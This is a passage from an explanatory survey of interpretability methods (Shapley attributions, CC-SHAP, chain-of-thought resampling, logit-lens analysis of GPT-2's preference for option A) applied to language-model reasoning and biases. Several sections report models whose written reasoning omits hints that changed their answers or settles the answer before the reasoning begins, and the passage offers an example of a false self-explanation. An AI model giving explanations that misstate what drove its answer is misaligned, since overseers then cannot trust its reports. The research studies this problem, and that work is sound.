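One reader suggested that the model may treat the altered number as a typo and use the number it expected, as people often do. Another pointed out that copying a number takes very little computation, so ignoring a copying error isn't very worrying. Ignoring the result of a calculation would be a stronger sign that the text doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

The author then used Shapley values to estimate which earlier numbers each later number depended on. The players are the earlier numbers, with underscores replacing any that are left out, and the payoff is the log-probability of the later number. If the model in effect takes a vote among three copies of a number, each copy gets a third of the credit. The author set the few negative credits to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

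Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as the result "3" depending heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. On the example text, more capable models also spread the credit more widely. The average entropy of the credits was 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, which is like dividing the credit equally among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers, respectively. Because the comparison uses a single text, it is weak evidence about the models in general.

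The order in which players join is only a way of averaging over coalitions, and each number keeps its place in the text. This answers a reader's objection that Shapley values assume players can join in any order, whereas order matters in language. The author's own reservations are more serious. Underscores make the text unlike anything the model normally processes, and the credits may not match how information flows inside the model. The author concluded that a naively optimistic view of chains of thought is wrong, but that the experiments aren't strong evidence of a problem that would be hard to fix.

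### Expressions and operators

A prompt for a maths problem often includes a few worked examples. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the mathematical expressions in those examples as players and leaves the other words in place. It uses expressions rather than single tokens because a token can mean different things in different contexts. For each expression, the method samples up to a fixed number of coalitions of every size. With 20 expressions and 10 samples per size, one problem takes at most 8,000 runs, compared with over a million for all coalitions.

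The payoff combines the model's confidence with whether its answer is correct. As printed, the formula multiplies the average log-probability of the answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it isn't. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a wrong answer would score 0 and a correct one would usually score below 0. The experiments presumably used another measure of confidence, or the credits would have the wrong signs.

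Xin and colleagues summarise each set of examples by counting the expressions with a positive average Shapley value. They report a "robust monotonic correlation" between this type of measure and accuracy. The average correlation for the simple count was 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.33 for Llama 3 and 0.31 for Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.14, −0.14 and −0.10 for a count of all the expressions. But the correlation for the positive count ranged from −0.63 to 0.82 across the 45 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, and was negative in eight of them. Some correlation is also to be expected when the payoff includes correctness. The credits may help someone choose good examples, but the expressions are part of the prompt, not of the model's reasoning.

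In *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) break down a model's output score into interactions between words, as SPEX does. Arithmetic depends on such interactions, since changing the 3 in "3 + 5" to a 4 raises the answer by 1, but the same change in "3 × 5" raises it by 5. For problems with one operation, Wen and colleagues link success to interactions between numbers and operators and to interactions among many words. Models that were weak at these problems relied more on "background" interactions. For problems with two operations, interactions among the operators and among the numbers mattered.

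Wen and colleagues call these abilities the models' internal mechanism. But if two programs give the same output score for every version of a prompt, their scores have the same interactions and the same Shapley values. The study also measures interactions as the model processes the problem. These measurements could distinguish programs that build up the same answer differently, but they would not show how the programs calculate each interaction.

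### Does an explanation depend on the same words as the answer?

One can also ask a model why it gave an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, developed CC-SHAP to compare the inputs behind an answer with those behind the model's explanation of it. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide it by the sum of all the values' sizes.
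2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Compare the two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

Suppose three input words have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the answer, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation. The score is about 0.2, because the first word matters most for the answer and the third for the explanation.

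Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 for explanations written after the answer, and its chat version scored 0.13. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, but scores showed no clear trend with model size. Average scores on three of the tasks ranged only from −0.21 to 0.35, so even the best explanations depended on a rather different mix of words than the answers did.

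Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests they examined measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could use separate internal pathways to answer and to explain, and both could happen to depend on the same words. They think the input words must contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation for the explanation to be faithful, but that this similarity isn't enough to establish faithfulness.

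Even the claim of necessity is open to doubt, because a model writing an explanation has to produce grammatical words and name the things it is discussing, which it doesn't have to do when choosing an answer. CC-SHAP averages over all the explanation's tokens, including these. The score also doesn't measure what the explanation means. A model that chose a flight for its low price might write "The price of $200 played no part in my choice". Both the answer and this false explanation would depend heavily on "$200".

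Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP scores the right explanation higher than a wrong one. They altered the facts a model answers from, mostly by adding a false one to its prompt. One altered model answers as if Rihanna were a researcher, and another as if she were a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first model, a good measure should score the explanation about a researcher higher than the one about a lawyer. Guessing would get half of these comparisons right.

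CC-SHAP did little better than guessing on fact-checking, object counting and multi-step reasoning, where it was right in 47 to 60 per cent of comparisons. On analogies between countries and cities, it was right in 32 to 35 per cent of comparisons for Qwen 2.5 7B and 90 to 94 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. Those extreme results are the least reliable, because a separate check suggested that the alterations had often failed on that task. None of the measures, including CC-SHAP, consistently beat guessing. Most of the explanations were synthetic, which gave Zaman and Srivastava better control but made the test less like normal use.

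Researchers still use "faithfulness" and "self-consistency" loosely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which studies how storing a model's numbers less precisely affects its explanations, lists CC-SHAP as a faithfulness metric but describes it as a test of self-consistency.

### When a model reasons before it answers

Reading the chain of thought isn't a reliable way to find a bias, because it often omits what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 open models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate across all models was 53.9 per cent. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement.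 Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Written reasoning also makes it harder to attribute the answer to the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains an anchor of 65, and the model writes "It is probably a bit lower than 65" before answering 50. If a researcher deletes the anchor from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the number is still in the text, and the anchor may get almost no credit. If the model writes new reasoning for every coalition, the anchor's credit includes its effect on that reasoning. This takes many computationally intensive runs per coalition, so Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as the players instead.

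Deleting a step can also leave text that no longer makes sense and that the model would probably never have written, for example if the next sentence begins "But that can't be right". Resampling avoids this by going back to the point before a sentence and having the model write many new continuations.

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's counterfactual importance by resampling the model's reasoning from that sentence onward. They select the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare the final answers with those the model gives when it keeps the original sentence. The importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 with the sentence and 0.5 with the alternatives, the importance is 0.22. Sentences in which the model plans or expresses doubt,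 for example by backtracking, were more important on average than those in which it recalls facts or does calculations.

The method can still underestimate a sentence's importance, because models often return to an idea after it is removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times one must remove an idea before it stops coming back. It also proposes a stricter version of the importance score, which compares the original with continuations in which the idea never appears.

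### How much each step matters

Resampling shows what the model might have written, but someone who wants to explain a particular chain of thought may prefer a method that needs less computation. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) start from the existing text and remove its sentences or steps one at a time. They record how each removal changes the log-probability of every later step, then fit a linear formula to the results. These credits aren't Shapley values. In the basic version, which has no penalty on large coefficients, the formula reproduces the effect of each removal. It can therefore miss the importance of a repeated fact, as can other methods that remove one piece at a time.

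Wei and colleagues tested the method, AttriCoT, by removing the highest-ranked steps first and adding up the falls in log-probability. The total was larger than with a similar method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For one model's solutions to school-level maths problems, the total was 231 with AttriCoT, 196 with the *Thought Anchors* method, and 136 when GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, read the solutions and ranked the steps. AttriCoT had an advantage in this test because it ranks steps by such falls.

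The comparison suggests that reading a step is a poor way to judge its influence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changes the probability that the model will reach its original answer, using 50 new continuations before and after the step. In one geometry solution, the sentence "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect. A later sentence questioning the coordinates of one point looked much the same but raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

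Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8 per cent of steps met this standard in their main test of Qwen3-1.7B, with its "thinking" mode off. They then asked language models to identify these steps from the text and trained others specifically for the task. The table shows the trained models' scores, where 1 is the maximum and chance is about 0.02. The 50 continuations give only an estimate of each step's effect, so even a perfect judge couldn't score 1. The last column shows roughly what such a judge could score.

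| Final answer | Trained models | Achievable score |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best model without special training reached only about a ninth of the achievable score. The result was better for incorrect answers, perhaps partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easier to identify.

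A step with no measured effect can still be logically necessary. If the model would have done the same calculation anyway, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on that calculation. This is why Du and colleagues' measure can disagree with counterfactual importance, which compares the step with something different.

Their experiment with a misleading hint is the most relevant to biases. Qwen3-1.7B, now with thinking on, judged 100 stories in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. Without a hint, it answered in 37 per cent of cases that the narrator was not in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that answer, the figure rose to 95 per cent, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint seems to have largely settled the answer before the reasoning began, so the written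 steps would be a poor place to look for the cause of the bias.

Other models also settle on answers early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They included only cases where the full reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

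Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer, even when the model appears to be checking its work. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b gave the same answer in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent, so the later text can still affect the answer if it contains enough errors. The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion, because they removed all the later text, which might have corrected the errors, when they changed the earlier numbers, but left the earlier text intact when they changed the later ones.

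### A preference inside GPT-2

Evidence from inside a model can show what produces a bias. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of GPT-2's tendency to choose the first option in multiple-choice questions. They tested four sizes of the model on five sets of questions whose correct answer was never A. GPT2-Large chose A between 97.6 and 100 per cent of the time, while GPT2-XL, the largest version, chose it between 17 and 98 per cent of the time.

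Each layer of a language model adds numbers to a running total, which the last layer converts into scores for every possible next token. Li and Gao applied the same conversion, a technique known as the logit lens, to individual attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and to the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately. They then compared the scores for "A" and the correct letter. The largest leads for "A" came from layers near the end. In GPT2-Large, one set of stored numbers contributed to this lead in every dataset, and its highest-scoring tokens included "A", "An" and "Aires". The last one or two layers scored the correct letter higher, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier layers.

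A prompt attribution can't provide this kind of evidence, which identifies a component that promotes "A" and predicts that changing that component will weaken the preference for "A". Li and Gao tested the prediction by subtracting the numbers for "A" and adding eight times the numbers for the correct letter. GPT2-Large's accuracy rose to between 96.7 and 100 per cent.

However, the correct option was always B in the two-option test, so a model edited to favour B would answer every question correctly without reasoning better. In the other tests, the edit may also have supplied the correct letter. Subtracting only the numbers for "A" would have better tested whether the component causes the preference. In another experiment, Li and Gao swapped the attention that one head in GPT2-Medium gave to "A" and to the correct letter. This corrected over 90 per cent of answers in the two-option test,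 but at most 28 per cent in the others.

Finding the component also doesn't prove that the preference is an error. A behavioural test is more useful for that. The preference persisted when the questions and options were random characters or words, which gave the model no reason to favour A. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Li and Gao don't know whether larger models have the same bias or produce it in the same way.

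A similar study of anchoring could look inside the model for a provisional estimate that starts at the anchor and then moves. If changing that estimate changed the answer as expected, this would support the first of the two procedures at the start of this section over the second. Shapley values of the prompt could not provide that support.

### Attention heads as players

Researchers can also apply Shapley's formula to a model's internal parts. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024), the players are attention heads, which can be switched off individually, and the payoff is the model's performance on a language task. The method samples orders in which to remove the heads and, in each order, stops counting contributions once fewer than half of the heads remain. It also stops sampling a head once it is clear enough whether the head's value is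 positive or negative.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated Shapley values for all 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 school-level maths problems, using only interactions between pairs of heads. The most important heads were mainly in layers 8 to 16 of the model's 22. The paper connects this with earlier evidence that middle layers do complex reasoning. But the values measure only how much each head contributes, and a head could contribute a lot by carrying information that another part of the model uses to reason.

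A head can be divided further into its query, key and value. The query and key determine which tokens it takes information from, and the value determines what information it passes on. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats these as three players, each of which can use information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. There are only eight combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. They show how much of the head's importance comes from each part.

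As with words, the researcher has to choose what replaces a removed attention head, and removing many heads may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. To study a bias, a researcher could use its size as the payoff. For anchoring, this could be how much an estimate rises when a high anchor replaces a low one. The Shapley values would then divide that rise among the heads and suggest which ones to examine, but finding out what those heads compute would still require an analysis like Li and Gao's.
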